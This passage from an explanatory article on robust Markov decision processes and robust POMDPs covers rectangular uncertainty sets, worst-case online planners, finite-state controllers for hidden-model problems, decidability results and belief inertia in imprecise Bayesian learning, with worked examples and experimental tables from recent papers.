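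If every state's value starts at 0, the first sweep gives the immediate rewards, 10 for a working machine and −10 for a broken one. In the second sweep, the worst case for running fast is a 0.4 chance of a breakdown. The next state is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, so running fast is worth 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8. Running slowly is worth 7 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10) = 14.2, so the agent runs the machine slowly. A planner that used only the best guess of a 0.2 chance of a breakdown would value running fast at 15.4 and choose to run fast.

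Each sweep cuts the largest error by at least a tenth, and the robust values converge to about 56.0 for a working machine and 40.4 for a broken one. The table shows what each speed earns when the machine starts out working.

| Policy | Return if running fast breaks it 20% of the time | Return if running fast breaks it 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always fast (best guess) | 69.5 | 47.1 |
| Always slow (robust) | 56.0 | 56.0 |

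The robust agent gives up 13.5 if the best guess is right and gains 8.9 if the worst case is right. A Bayesian agent that had to choose one speed permanently, and thought only these two cases were possible, would run the machine slowly only if it gave the worst case a probability above about 60 per cent.

### When a coin toss helps

In an sa-rectangular set, Nature picks the transition probabilities separately for each state-action pair. The agent then has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Wang and Atia (2026) show in *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* that this also holds when the agent maximises its long-run average reward instead of a discounted sum.

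In an s-rectangular set, Nature still chooses the transition probabilities separately for each state, but the probabilities for different actions in the same state can depend on each other. The agent may then need to randomise. One of Grand-Clément's examples has a start state with two actions. The first leads to a good state, worth 1, with probability p and otherwise to a bad state, worth 0. The second leads to the good state with probability 1 − p and otherwise to the bad one. If p can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, either action alone has a worst-case expected value of 0.2, but choosing between them with a fair coin gives 0.5 whatever p is. In an sa-rectangular version, Nature could give both actions a 0.2 chance of reaching the good state, so the coin toss would also have a worst case of 0.2.

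The coin helps only if Nature's choice cannot depend on how it lands. This is the usual convention, and *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) adopts it. Randomising can still be hard to justify to the people affected. Grand-Clément gives the example of health care, where a random number would help to decide a patient's treatment.

### Why planners use rectangular sets

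Planning becomes much harder if the unknown probabilities in different states can depend on each other arbitrarily. Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem showed in 2013 that for general sets of models, it is NP-hard just to compute the worst-case return of one fixed policy. An efficient algorithm for this would also solve every other problem in NP efficiently. The problem is still NP-hard if the set is convex. The best policy may also have to depend on past events, because what happens in one state can be evidence about the probabilities in another.

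Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) explain in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* why rectangular sets avoid this. The robust Bellman equation takes a separate minimum for each state, and the result is correct only if a single model in the set attains all these minima. A rectangular set always contains such a model, because the worst cases for each state can be combined into one model. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that s-rectangular and sa-rectangular sets are the only ones for which this kind of step-by-step calculation works with every reward function.

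Other sets work for some reward functions. In an r-rectangular set, every transition distribution is a known mixture of a few unknown factors, which might describe how a disease progresses in different groups of patients. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, the worst version of each factor is the one that leads to the lowest-valued next states on average. That version is the same for every state, so one model attains every minimum. If the reward also depends on the next state, the worst version can differ from state to state, and the method fails.

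Researchers introduced r-rectangular sets to make robust planning less pessimistic. But Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that whenever the step-by-step calculation works for such a set, some rectangular set gives every policy the same worst-case return. A designer who wants a less pessimistic answer than any rectangular set can give therefore cannot use the exact step-by-step calculation.

Rectangular problems, by contrast, have good algorithms. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows how to write many of them as linear programs, including those that set lower and upper limits on each probability. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L<sub>p</sub> Uncertainty Sets* (2026) proves strongly polynomial bounds for the policy iteration method when the set limits either the total change in the probabilities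 or the largest single change. "Strongly polynomial" means that the number of arithmetic steps grows moderately with the size of the problem and doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have.

### The price of treating errors as independent

A robot has to make two crossings, and each slip reduces its reward by 10. The chance of slipping is p at one crossing and 0.3 − p at the other, because the wind that ices one keeps the other dry. The robot knows only that p is between 0.05 and 0.25.

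The expected loss from both crossings is 10p + 10(0.3 − p) = 3 for every p, so the true worst-case value is −3. A rectangular set has to let the two slip chances vary separately, so it includes a model in which both are 0.25 and the expected loss is 5. If the robot can take a detour with a loss of 4, the rectangular planner takes it, and the robot does 1 unit worse on average than if it had crossed, under every possible value of p.

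Massas and Indelman (2026), in *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, note that enlarging a set to make it rectangular can only lower a policy's worst-case value. The value computed from the enlarged set is therefore never too high. But enlarging the set lowers the value of some policies more than others, which is why the detour ranks higher. Here the designer could avoid the problem by treating the two crossings as one action with a known expected cost of 3. This is harder when hundreds of states share the same unknown quantity.

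*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) measures this effect in larger problems. In one of them, a controller communicates with a Mars rover through unreliable satellite channels. The chance that a message gets through depends on the rover's position, in a known way, and on the channel's reliability, which is unknown but the same everywhere. The usual method estimates a separate interval for each transition probability, here from 100,000 recorded runs. For the policy that was in fact best, these intervals showed only that the chance of success was between 0 and 0.797. Requiring each channel to have the same reliability everywhere narrowed the range to between 0.488 and 0.515 with the same data, and increased the calculation time from 92 to 115 seconds.

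Their method still ends with a rectangular set, but a much smaller one. Suppose the data put p, the slip chance at the first crossing, between 0.05 and 0.20, and, after many more attempts, put the slip chance at the second between 0.20 and 0.28. Treated separately, these intervals give a worst case of 4.8, so the robot takes the detour. But if the two chances add up to 0.3, the second interval implies that p is between 0.02 and 0.10. Together, the two intervals put p between 0.05 and 0.10, and so the second slip chance between 0.20 and 0.25. The rectangular worst case is now 3.5, and the robot crosses. If the robot knew only the original range for p, the method would change nothing.

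### Planning from the current state

Value iteration updates every state, which is impossible if there are too many to list. An online planner instead replans at every step, as the repair robot did. It uses a simulator to explore what might follow from the current state and works out only the next action.

*Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025) adapts a planner called sparse sampling to sets of models. Each model in the set can move up to a share ρ of the probability from the outcomes that the simulator predicts to any others. The paper also assumes a failure state, worth 0, from which the agent never escapes. The worst model therefore moves the share ρ from the best outcomes to failure. Suppose the simulator produces ten next states worth 10, 10, 9, 8, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3, which average 7. With ρ at 0.2, the planner replaces the two tens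 with zeros and gets an average of 5.

Each such update removes at least a fraction ρ of the later value. If ρ is 0.1 at every step, a reward 20 steps away counts for at most 12 per cent of its size, even before ordinary discounting, so the agent becomes short-sighted. To limit this, Shazman and colleagues used the worst-case update only in states where they knew the simulator was unreliable.

The method works with any number of states, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead. With four actions and 50 samples for each, looking three steps ahead means 200<sup>3</sup>, or 8 million, end points. Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind strong programs for chess and Go, reduces computation by concentrating on promising branches. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025) built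 a robust version and proved that its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n simulations, the same rate as the standard version. Massas and Indelman object that the worst-case step in this robust version still has to consider every state.

Massas and Indelman's planner tracks the total probability of outcomes it hasn't sampled yet. Because rewards have a known minimum and maximum, this gives firm lower and upper limits on each action's worst-case value. The planner can stop as soon as one action's lower limit is above the upper limits of all the others. Similar limits hold for any fixed policy even when the set isn't rectangular, but computing them still requires solving the harder minimisation.

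### Gains and losses in experiments

Shazman and colleagues tested their planner on FrozenLake, a grid where an agent must reach a goal without slipping into a hole. In the real environment, the agent moved in its intended direction 40 per cent of the time. The simulator overstated this probability by ρ in squares next to holes, so at ρ = 0.6 the simulated agent never slipped there. The table gives average returns over 1,000 runs in the real environment. The standard planner scored 0.249 with an accurate simulator.

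| Error in the simulator (ρ) | Standard planner | Robust planner | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.172 | 0.177 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 0.123 | 0.171 | 38% |
| 0.4 | 0.098 | 0.126 | 19% |
| 0.6 | 0.080 | 0.118 | 22% |

At ρ = 0.1 the difference is smaller than the standard error of either figure. With larger errors the robust planner is clearly better, but it always recovers less than half of the performance lost to the wrong simulator, so an accurate model would have helped much more. The test also favoured the robust planner, because the researchers gave it the exact size of the simulator's error, which meant the set always contained the true model, right at its edge.

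In their other test, CartPole, the agent has to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, and the pole wobbles more in a narrow zone of the track than it does in the simulator. When the extra wobble was small, the robust planner's caution gave it a lower return than the standard planner, which used the same faulty simulator. As the wobble grew, the standard planner's return fell while the robust planner's stayed nearly constant, and the robust planner ended up with a higher return and completed a larger share of its runs.

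In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared robust and ordinary agents that also had to respect a safety limit. In one task, an underpowered car had to climb out of a valley without exceeding a set speed. Both agents learned to reach the top with the gravity used in training. When the researchers made gravity 20 per cent stronger, the robust agent received a much smaller penalty for speeding. In a grid world that was slippery only during testing, the ordinary agent took the shortest path and risked breaking the safety limit, while the robust agent took a longer path that stayed within it. Each extra step reduced the robust agent's reward by 0.1, and that loss would have been needless if the ground had not been slippery.

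Planning for the worst-case return doesn't by itself keep an agent within a safety limit. When Ma and colleagues trained a simulated running robot with a limit on its energy use, a robust method that ignored the limit scored highest but used more energy than allowed. A common way to enforce a limit is to penalize violations and search for the right penalty. Ma and colleagues prove that this method can fail to find the best safe policy in a robust MDP. In their counterexample, different models are worst for the reward and for the limit.

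Dam and colleagues also report that their robust search beat the standard version on FrozenLake and on a gambling problem when the simulator was wrong. But in the tests by Shazman and colleagues and in Ma and colleagues' car and grid tasks, the planning model was too optimistic because it assumed too little slipping, wobble or gravity, and robust planning corrects for that kind of error. If a model is already too pessimistic, worst-case planning makes an overcautious plan even more cautious.

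### Breaking ties in the worst case

Two policies can have the same worst-case return but very different returns under other models. In an example from Abate and colleagues, an agent earns rewards in only one state. One action is twice as likely as the other to take it there under every model in the set except the worst, where both probabilities are zero. Every policy therefore has a worst-case return of 0, so a worst-case planner may pick the inferior action.

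Abate and colleagues propose that a policy should also be best-effort, meaning that no other policy does at least as well under every model in the set and better under at least one. This is slightly stricter than maximality, because it also rules out a policy when the better alternative only ties with it under some models. They prove that every s-rectangular problem has a policy that is both best-effort and optimal in the worst case. To find one, their algorithm computes all the policies with the best worst case, then keeps those that do best under the most favourable model. If several remain, it compares how fast their values change as the model moves away from the worst case or the best case.

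They tested the idea on grids where the agent could make each move in two ways. One had a fixed chance p of slipping, and the other had a chance somewhere between q and p, where q is smaller. Both have the same worst case, but the second is never worse and may be better. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing MDPs, kept whichever action it found first. On a grid with 10,000 states, it chose the better action in 21 per cent of states when that action came second in the list and in 85 per cent when it came first. With the tie-break, it chose the better action in every state, and the running time when the better action came second rose from about 49 to 54 seconds.

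A best-effort rule would also make the agent that feared a meteor pull the better arm of the safe gambling machine, where it had been indifferent between the two. But the rule breaks only exact ties, so it can't stop the robot from taking its detour. Abate and colleagues suggest extending it to policies whose worst cases are nearly optimal. Someone would then have to decide how much of the guarantee to give up.

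### How large should the set be?

Designers seldom know in advance how large their model's error is, and Shazman and colleagues call estimating it reliably an open problem. *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2019) describes the usual method, which is to centre the set on the observed frequencies and make it large enough to contain the true probabilities with a chosen confidence. The worst-case return over the set is then, with the same confidence, a lower bound on the agent's actual return.

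For the workshop machine, the robust agent switches to running fast once the highest breakdown probability in its set falls below about 0.31. If one fast run in five breaks the machine, the top of a 95 per cent interval falls below that threshold after roughly 50 fast runs, and the top of a 99.9 per cent interval after roughly 135. A large model needs more data, because the stated confidence must hold for all its probabilities at once. Schnitzer and colleagues use 99.9 per cent confidence overall and divide the permitted chance of error among the separate estimates. With a thousand estimates, each interval would need 99.9999 per cent confidence, and the agent would need data from about 300 fast runs before it switched.

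Such sets are larger than they need to be. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) points out that a confidence region protects against errors for every possible way of valuing the next states, but a planner needs protection only for the values it computes. For example, an error that moves probability between two equally good states does no harm. The paper constructs smaller sets that give the same guarantee. However, its method starts from a prior over transition models, and how much smaller the sets are depends on that prior. A designer who turned to sets to avoid choosing a prior would therefore still have to choose one.

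If the true probabilities lie outside the set, the guarantee no longer holds. In the workshop example, the designer marked only the breakdown probability at the fast speed as uncertain. The robust agent runs the machine slowly because it takes the breakdown probability at that speed to be exactly 0.1. If that probability is really 0.3, the agent earns 33.9 instead of the guaranteed 56.0. Running the machine fast would have earned 69.5 if the best guess for that speed was right.

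The agent's possible loss depends on the stakes as well as the size of the error. If, at every step, a share ε of the probability lies outside what the set allows, the return can fall short of the guarantee by up to ε × D × γ/(1 − γ), where D is the difference in value between the best and worst next states. For the machine, this limit is 0.2 × 15.6 × 9, or about 28, and the actual shortfall was 22. If one possible next state were worse than the others by 1,000, an error of one percentage point could leave the return about 90 below the guarantee.

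More data won't necessarily reveal the problem. If the machine wears out, an agent with a long record will have a narrow set around an outdated figure.

Schnitzer and colleagues' method provides a partial check on the assumed structure, because it can show that no value of the shared quantities fits all the intervals, which leaves the set of models empty. If the data put the slip chance between 0.20 and 0.25 at one crossing and between 0.15 and 0.20 at the other, no p satisfies both, and the designer has evidence that the two chances don't add up to 0.3. The planner can then fall back on the separate intervals, which always allow at least one model and so could not have given this warning on their own. The check works only when the observations conflict with the assumed structure, so it would miss a change in the weather that made both crossings more slippery after the robot finished collecting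 data.

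## What changes when the agent cannot see the full state?

In the workshop example, the agent always knew whether its machine was working. Suppose the machine is inside a sealed casing, and the agent can only listen to it. The agent then faces a robust POMDP, which is a POMDP whose probabilities the designer knows only to lie within a set. Both the signal and the transition probabilities can be uncertain. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a designer can always turn uncertainty about signals into uncertainty about transitions by making the latest signal part of the state.

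The aim is still to find the policy with the best worst-case return. But because the agent doesn't see the states, the policy has to map the history of actions and signals, rather than the current state, to the next action.

### Why a single belief is not enough

In an ordinary POMDP, the agent can replace its whole history with a belief b, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states. After action a and signal z, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

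b′(s′) ∝ O(z | s′) Σ<sub>s</sub> P(s′ | s, a) b(s),

where P is the transition model and O gives the probability of each signal in each state. The formula needs a definite P, and in a robust POMDP the agent has a whole set of them.

Suppose the machine starts working, and each fast run breaks it with probability p, which is between 0.1 and 0.4. It rattles on 80 per cent of runs if it is broken and on 20 per cent if it isn't. After one fast run and a rattle, the probability that the machine is broken is 31 per cent if p is 0.1 and 73 per cent if p is 0.4.

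The agent then runs the machine again and hears nothing. Even if the agent knows that p was 0.1 on the second run, the probability that the machine is broken is now 13 per cent or 43 per cent, depending on what p was on the first run. So nature's earlier choice affects what the agent can infer from the later silence, but the agent never observes that choice.

The agent could keep a separate belief for every model, but if p can change between runs, it needs one for every sequence of values p could take. With only two possible values, ten runs allow 1,024 sequences. An agent that acts on the worst of its current beliefs can also abandon its own plan, as the maximin agent did with the urn. In their proofs, Bovy and colleagues use a richer summary that tracks the possible histories and nature's policy.

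### When nature chooses, and what it sees

In a robust MDP with an sa-rectangular set, it makes no difference whether nature fixes its model once or picks again at every step. Garud Iyengar proved this in 2005 for discounted returns and for problems with a fixed number of steps. The agent has a best policy that needs no memory, so nature gains nothing by varying its choice. When the state is hidden, the agent usually needs memory, and nature can then gain by varying its choice.

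Bovy and colleagues call the moment at which nature's choices become fixed "stickiness", and illustrate it with a delivery drone. A dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but constant probability, so nature's choice is fixed from the start. Wind keeps changing, so nature can choose again at every step. In an intermediate case, a town might try different positions for the monitors around its no-fly zones before settling on one.

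One of their examples shows that the timing can change the best achievable value. In this retelling, the agent is in room X or room Y and must search the left or right side for a hidden prize.

- In room X, the prize is 200 on the left with probability p, and otherwise 100 on the right.
- In room Y, the prize is 200 on the right with probability q, and otherwise 100 on the left.

Both p and q can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. The agent can't see which room it is in, but it can see a lamp that is blue half the time and amber the other half. If the lamp is blue, the agent is always in room Y, and if it is amber, the agent is in room X nine times in ten.

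When the lamp is amber, the agent's best policy is to search the left side with probability 1/3. This policy is worth 66.7 in room X, whatever p is, and 63.3 + 10q once the one-in-ten chance of room Y is included. When the lamp is blue, searching left with probability 0.7 is worth 70 − 10q. If nature must use the same q for both colours, the q terms cancel and the agent averages 66.7 whatever nature does.

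If q can depend on the lamp's color, the worst case is 0.1 for amber and 0.9 for blue, and the same policy averages only 62.7. The agent then does better by searching left with probability 2/3 when the lamp is blue, which averages 66.7 for every q.

| Chance of searching left when the lamp is blue | Worst-case value if nature fixes q at the start | Worst-case value if nature picks q after seeing the lamp |
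|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 66.7 | 62.7 |
| 2/3 | 65.5 | 65.5 |

The best achievable value is therefore 66.7 if nature commits to q and 65.5 if it doesn't. The agent could also get 66.7 if nature picked q after the lamp came on but couldn't see the colour, because nature would have no basis for choosing a different q for each colour. In a longer version of the example, the value is 74.0 if nature's choices are fixed from the start, 71.9 if each becomes fixed once it might have had an effect, and 70.8 if they never become fixed.

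The order of moves within a step can matter much more, for the same reason as in the earlier lottery examples. In an example from Bovy and colleagues with no hidden state, the agent can expect 150 from tossing a coin if nature moves first, but only 30 if nature sees the action before choosing.

A designer who isn't sure about the timing can assume that nature can change its choice at every step. This includes the case where nature never changes its choice, so the guarantee holds either way. In the lamp example, this assumption lowers the guarantee by 1.2, while wrongly assuming that nature's choice is fixed could leave the agent 4 below its supposed guarantee. But a credal set over possible worlds usually represents one unknown, unchanging world, so the cautious assumption usually adds models the agent doesn't believe in, much as the rectangular hull does.

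Researchers have not always stated which assumption they made. Bovy and colleagues classify six earlier methods and find that four let nature change its choice and move after the agent, while two have it choose once, before the agent moves. One of the six defines its problem with a fixed unknown model but solves it as if the model could change.

They also show that a robust POMDP is a two-player game between the agent and nature, in which both may see only part of the state. The game's state combines the state of the world with a record of the choices nature has committed to. For problems with a fixed number of steps, they prove that the game has an equilibrium. Some policy therefore achieves the best worst-case value, and the agent can guarantee that value whether or not it knows nature's strategy in advance. It is still unknown whether an equilibrium exists for discounted returns over an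 infinite horizon.

### Plan, find the worst model, plan again

Most practical methods avoid beliefs and search for a finite-state controller, a small machine with a fixed number of memory nodes. At each step, the current node and the latest signal determine the probability of each action and the next node. A two-node controller for the workshop could use one node for "no recent rattle" and the other for "rattled last time". Combining a controller with a model gives an ordinary Markov chain, so a program can calculate its value exactly. The agent follows the controller from start to finish without replanning, so it is a committed agent.

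Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, look for good controllers by repeating a loop:

1. Take one model from the set, at first the one in the middle of all the intervals.
2. Work out an approximate policy for that model with a fast method, such as one that assumes the agent will see the full state after its next action.
3. Simulate the policy and train a recurrent neural network, which has a memory, to imitate it.
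4. Group the network's memory states into a few clusters, and use these as the nodes of a controller.
5. Calculate the controller's worst-case cost by applying the robust Bellman equation to every pair of state and memory node.
6. Use a linear program to find a single model in the set that is bad for this controller, and return to step 2 with that model.

The program runs the loop up to 50 times and keeps the best controller. Step 5 lets nature choose differently for each memory node, so the true worst case is never worse than the calculated one. But step 6 is a heuristic, and because of the neural network, no round is guaranteed to improve on the last.

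They tested the method on four problems. In Aircraft, the agent must avoid another plane without knowing exactly how responsive the pilot is or how often the other plane turns. The other three are grid worlds in which the agent must avoid patrols, evade a pursuer or intercept another robot. Each action costs 1, and a collision or similar failure costs 100. The table compares the pessimistic loop with the same kind of training on the middle model alone. It shows the median worst-case cost over 20 runs, so lower is better. The last column shows the best worst-case cost for an agent that could see everything.

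| Problem | States | Pessimistic loop | Middle model only | Full visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 13,552 | 103.0 | 105.9 | 94.2 |
| Avoid | 10,225 | 20.2 | 18.8 | 18.1 |
| Evade | 4,261 | 38.0 | 36.6 | 31.2 |
| Intercept | 4,802 | 79.7 | 110.5 | 17.0 |

The pessimistic loop was much better on Intercept and slightly better on Aircraft, but worse on the other two. Clustering the memory states differently cut its cost to 56.2 on Intercept and 18.5 on Avoid. Training on one fixed model is also risky. On Avoid, using the upper end of every interval worked slightly better than the pessimistic loop and using the lower end worked very badly, but a designer would not know in advance which to choose.

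Intercept also has by far the largest gap between the loop's cost and the cost with full visibility. The agent has to gather information in this problem, but the fast method in step 2 gives it no reason to, because the method assumes the state will soon be visible anyway. Part of the gap is unavoidable for any agent that can't see the state, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

An earlier method, sequential convex programming, requires the designer to set the number of memory nodes in advance. With three nodes, it reached a cost of 116.0 on Aircraft, against 103.3 for the pessimistic loop with the better clustering. It did best on Intercept, but only with three nodes. With nine, it did worse than the loop on all four problems, perhaps because the extra variables caused it to get stuck in poor solutions. But the loop was slower. On Aircraft, its most computationally demanding configuration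 took nearly three hours per run, while the earlier method with three nodes took about 19 minutes.

### A finite list of hidden models

When the designer can list the possible environments, the problem can be written as a hidden-model POMDP, which is a finite list of POMDPs with the same actions and signals. One of them is the real environment throughout, but the agent doesn't know which. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) introduces the idea with a small grid in which an obstacle is in one of three rows. The agent can detect an obstacle in its own row but doesn't know its own position, and wind sometimes blows it south. A controller designed for any one of the three grids hits the obstacle at least once on average in one of the others. A two-node controller designed for all three uses its memory to work out where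 the obstacle is, and has at most about a 2 per cent chance of hitting it.

The algorithm starts with a rough controller and finds the model in the list where the controller does worst. It then adjusts the controller's probabilities in ten small steps, each in the direction that most improves the controller's value in that model. It repeats this process until time runs out and returns the best controller it has found. Improving the controller for one model can make it worse for another, so progress isn't steady, and the final controller may not be the best possible.

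Checking every model would take too long if there were many. But most of the models predict the same effects for most actions, so the algorithm merges the shared parts into one structure and uses a verification program to search it for the worst model.

The experiments directly compare worst-case planning with planning from a single prior. From each list, the researchers drew ten models at random. They gave two solvers a POMDP that started in each of the ten with equal probability, which is what a Bayesian with a uniform prior over those models would plan with. They gave the worst-case algorithm the same ten models. The table shows how the resulting controllers did in the worst model of the full list, averaged over ten draws. Worst-case planning on the full list scores 1, and higher is better. Every method had an hour.

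| Problem | Models | States | Uniform prior on ten models (better solver) | Worst case of the same ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, smaller list | 81 | 299 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Network | 140 | about 4,000 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Avoid | 1,600 | about 13,000 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Rover | about 6,000 | 86 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Obstacles, larger list | about 12,000 | 380 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| DPM | about 131,000 | 737 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

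With the three longer lists, planning for the worst of ten models beat the uniform prior, and planning for the worst of the full list did better still. The advantage was largest on DPM. With the shorter lists, the results were mixed. On Network, the prior did best. On Avoid, both ten-model methods beat worst-case planning over all 1,600 models, probably because an hour wasn't long enough to solve the larger problem.

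The scores measure only performance in the worst model, which the worst-case algorithm tries to improve and the Bayesian solvers don't. In one detailed comparison on the larger Obstacles list, the solver with the better average across the ten models had the lower worst-case score. So the table shows that worst-case planning achieves its aim, but not how much performance it loses in more typical models.

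Larger state spaces need other methods. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the time needed to update a belief grows with the square of the number of states, while the number of possible beliefs grows exponentially with the number of steps. Their system trains a neural network by trial and error in a simulator, extracts a controller from it, and calculates the controller's exact value. The robust version finds the worst model for each controller, adds it to a growing collection, and trains the network on the whole collection in the next round, so fixing one weakness is less likely to bring back an old one. They report that the system beats the leading solvers on problems with many states, both for single POMDPs and for lists of hidden models.

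### What no algorithm can decide

In an ordinary POMDP with no limit on the number of steps, it is undecidable whether some policy achieves a given expected reward, meaning that no program can answer correctly in every case. Agents with a single prior face this problem, and so do robust planners, because an ordinary POMDP is a robust POMDP with only one model. No program can always determine how many memory nodes the best controller needs either, so designers have to guess or use a rule of thumb.

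In *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026) identify which questions remain answerable when the aim is a logical goal, such as never entering a dangerous state, instead of a reward. They prove that, for such goals, robust POMDPs with sa-rectangular sets, each given by a finite list of corners, are equivalent to partially observable games. A program can quickly translate either problem into the other, so results about the games also apply to these robust POMDPs. In the robust POMDPs they study, nature moves after the agent and can change its choice at every step.

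| Question | If both sides see the state | If the agent sees only signals |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent avoid a bad state whatever happens? | Linear time | Exponential time |
| Can it reach a goal with probability 1? | Linear time | Exponential time if nature sees the state, open if it doesn't |
| Can it avoid a bad state with at least a given probability? | Decidable, and a short proof can confirm either answer | Undecidable |

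The last row matters most for safety because designers of real systems can rarely rule out every accident and usually have to accept a small probability of one. A designer can still calculate the worst-case risk of a particular controller, but no program can determine in general whether a safer policy exists.

### How much sensor error can a policy tolerate?

Robust planning must start with a set of models. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) instead start with a finished controller and a minimum acceptable value, and ask how far the signal probabilities can move from the designer's estimates before the controller's value falls below that minimum.

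Suppose the workshop agent earns 10 for correctly deciding whether to repair the machine and nothing for a mistake. It repairs the machine only if it hears a rattle. This signal is correct 80 per cent of the time whether or not the machine needs repair, so the policy earns 8 on average. If the probability of each signal can be off by up to δ, the worst-case average is 8 − 10δ, so a designer who needs at least 6.5 can tolerate an error of up to 0.15.

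Larger problems have no such simple formula, but a larger δ never raises the worst-case value. A program can therefore search for the largest δ at which the controller still meets the minimum, testing one value at a time and halving the remaining range after each test.

The difficulty of the calculation also depends on whether nature can change the error over time. If the error can depend on the agent's whole history, it is enough to consider errors that depend on the controller's current memory node, and the calculation takes polynomial time. If the error must stay the same at every step, the known method can take exponential time. Letting the error change makes the analysis easier, just as rectangular sets make robust MDPs easier to solve. It also gives a safe answer for constant errors, because a controller that tolerates a changing error of a given size also tolerates a constant one.

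This check needs no credal set, so it suits a designer who can't say how wrong a sensor model might be. The designer still has to judge whether an error of 0.15 is plausible. The controllers also specify responses only to signals that are possible under the original model, so the check can't show how an agent would cope with a signal that its designer never expected.

### How large are the problems that researchers have solved?

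Kraske and colleagues analysed controllers for problems with tens of thousands of states. The largest problem for the pessimistic loop had 13,552 states, fewer than fourteen yes-or-no facts can produce. The longest list of hidden models had about 131,000 entries, roughly as many as seventeen yes-or-no unknowns would produce, and each model had only 737 states and three possible signals. An agent working in an office or on the internet would have to deal with far more facts, many of them about other agents.

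Neural networks can act in much larger worlds, but the guarantees come from calculating a controller's exact value, which requires an explicit model of the states. A network that acts without such a model may be robust, but its designer can only estimate its performance from simulations, which can easily miss a rare disaster.

These experiments also leave out the case in which every model is wrong. The "unseen" environments in the 2025 hidden-model tests came from the same list as the ten training models. These environments had the same states, actions and signals, and differed only in ways the designer had already written down.

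## Can an agent that holds a set of models still learn?

Most of the robust planners in these experiments use a set of models that the designer fixes in advance. An agent that acts for a long time should be able to narrow its set as evidence comes in, but prior-by-prior updating sometimes prevents this.

### When ignorance is permanent

Suppose a coin is either two-headed or fair, and the agent has no idea which. Its set contains every prior probability π of "two-headed" from 0 to 1. Let a be the probability of the evidence if the coin is two-headed, and b its probability if the coin is fair. Bayes' rule turns each π into

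π′ = aπ / (aπ + b(1 − π)).

If the evidence is possible under both hypotheses, a and b are above zero, so π = 0 gives π′ = 0 and π = 1 gives π′ = 1. The formula is continuous in π, so π′ also takes every value in between. The agent's range is therefore still 0 to 1 after the evidence. Philosophers call this belief inertia, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the problem back at least to a 1980 book by Isaac Levi.

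Ten heads in a row multiply the odds on "two-headed" by 1,024. This moves a model that started at one in 1,025 to one half, and one that started at one in a million to about one in a thousand. Every model except the two at the ends has moved a long way, but the range hasn't changed because the set contained so many sceptical models. Only a tail would change the range, because a two-headed coin can't produce one.

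The agent needs a range that stays some fixed distance from 0 and 1. Leaving out only the two end points doesn't help, because the remaining models still cover everything between them. If the range runs from 0.001 to 0.999, ten heads raise its lower end to about 0.51, and twenty raise it to 0.999.

Peter Walley thought inertia was not a problem. He argued that someone who starts with a trivial model of complete ignorance should expect to end with one, and that a nearly ignorant set can still lead to sensible conclusions. Susanna Rinard argued instead that complete ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief. *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley, 2022) argues that inertia isn't an issue for a large class of imprecise beliefs.

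A margin on the agent's forecasts isn't always enough, though. Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* that the agent can still fail to learn if the most extreme models in its set don't change with the evidence. If one model fixes a coin's chance of heads at 10 per cent and another fixes it at 90 per cent, the agent's forecast for the next toss will range from 0.1 to 0.9 no matter how many tosses it observes.

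### How much does a wide set slow learning?

An agent whose set of models avoids inertia may still learn slowly. Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis (2024) tested this with simulated gamblers in *The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians*. A follow-up, *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions* (2024), gives detailed results for the same task.

The players face a coin of unknown bias. In each game they watch four tosses and may then bet on a fifth or abstain, which earns nothing. A bet on heads costs δ and pays 1 if the coin lands heads, and a bet on tails costs 1 − δ and pays 1 if it lands tails. The program draws a new δ between 0 and 1 for every game. One test consists of 1,000 games with the same coin, and the researchers ran 1,000 tests for each of five biases.

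The Bayesian player starts with a flat prior over the coin's bias. After h heads in n tosses, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). The other players share a credal set but use different decision rules. The set's forecasts for heads run from (h + 1)/(n + 100) to (h + 99)/(n + 100), which is 0.01 to 0.99 before the first toss. The table shows the players' average choices with a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time. The top row shows what a player who knew the bias would do.

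| Player | Bets on heads | Bets on tails | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the bias | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Flat prior | 899 | 101 | 0 |
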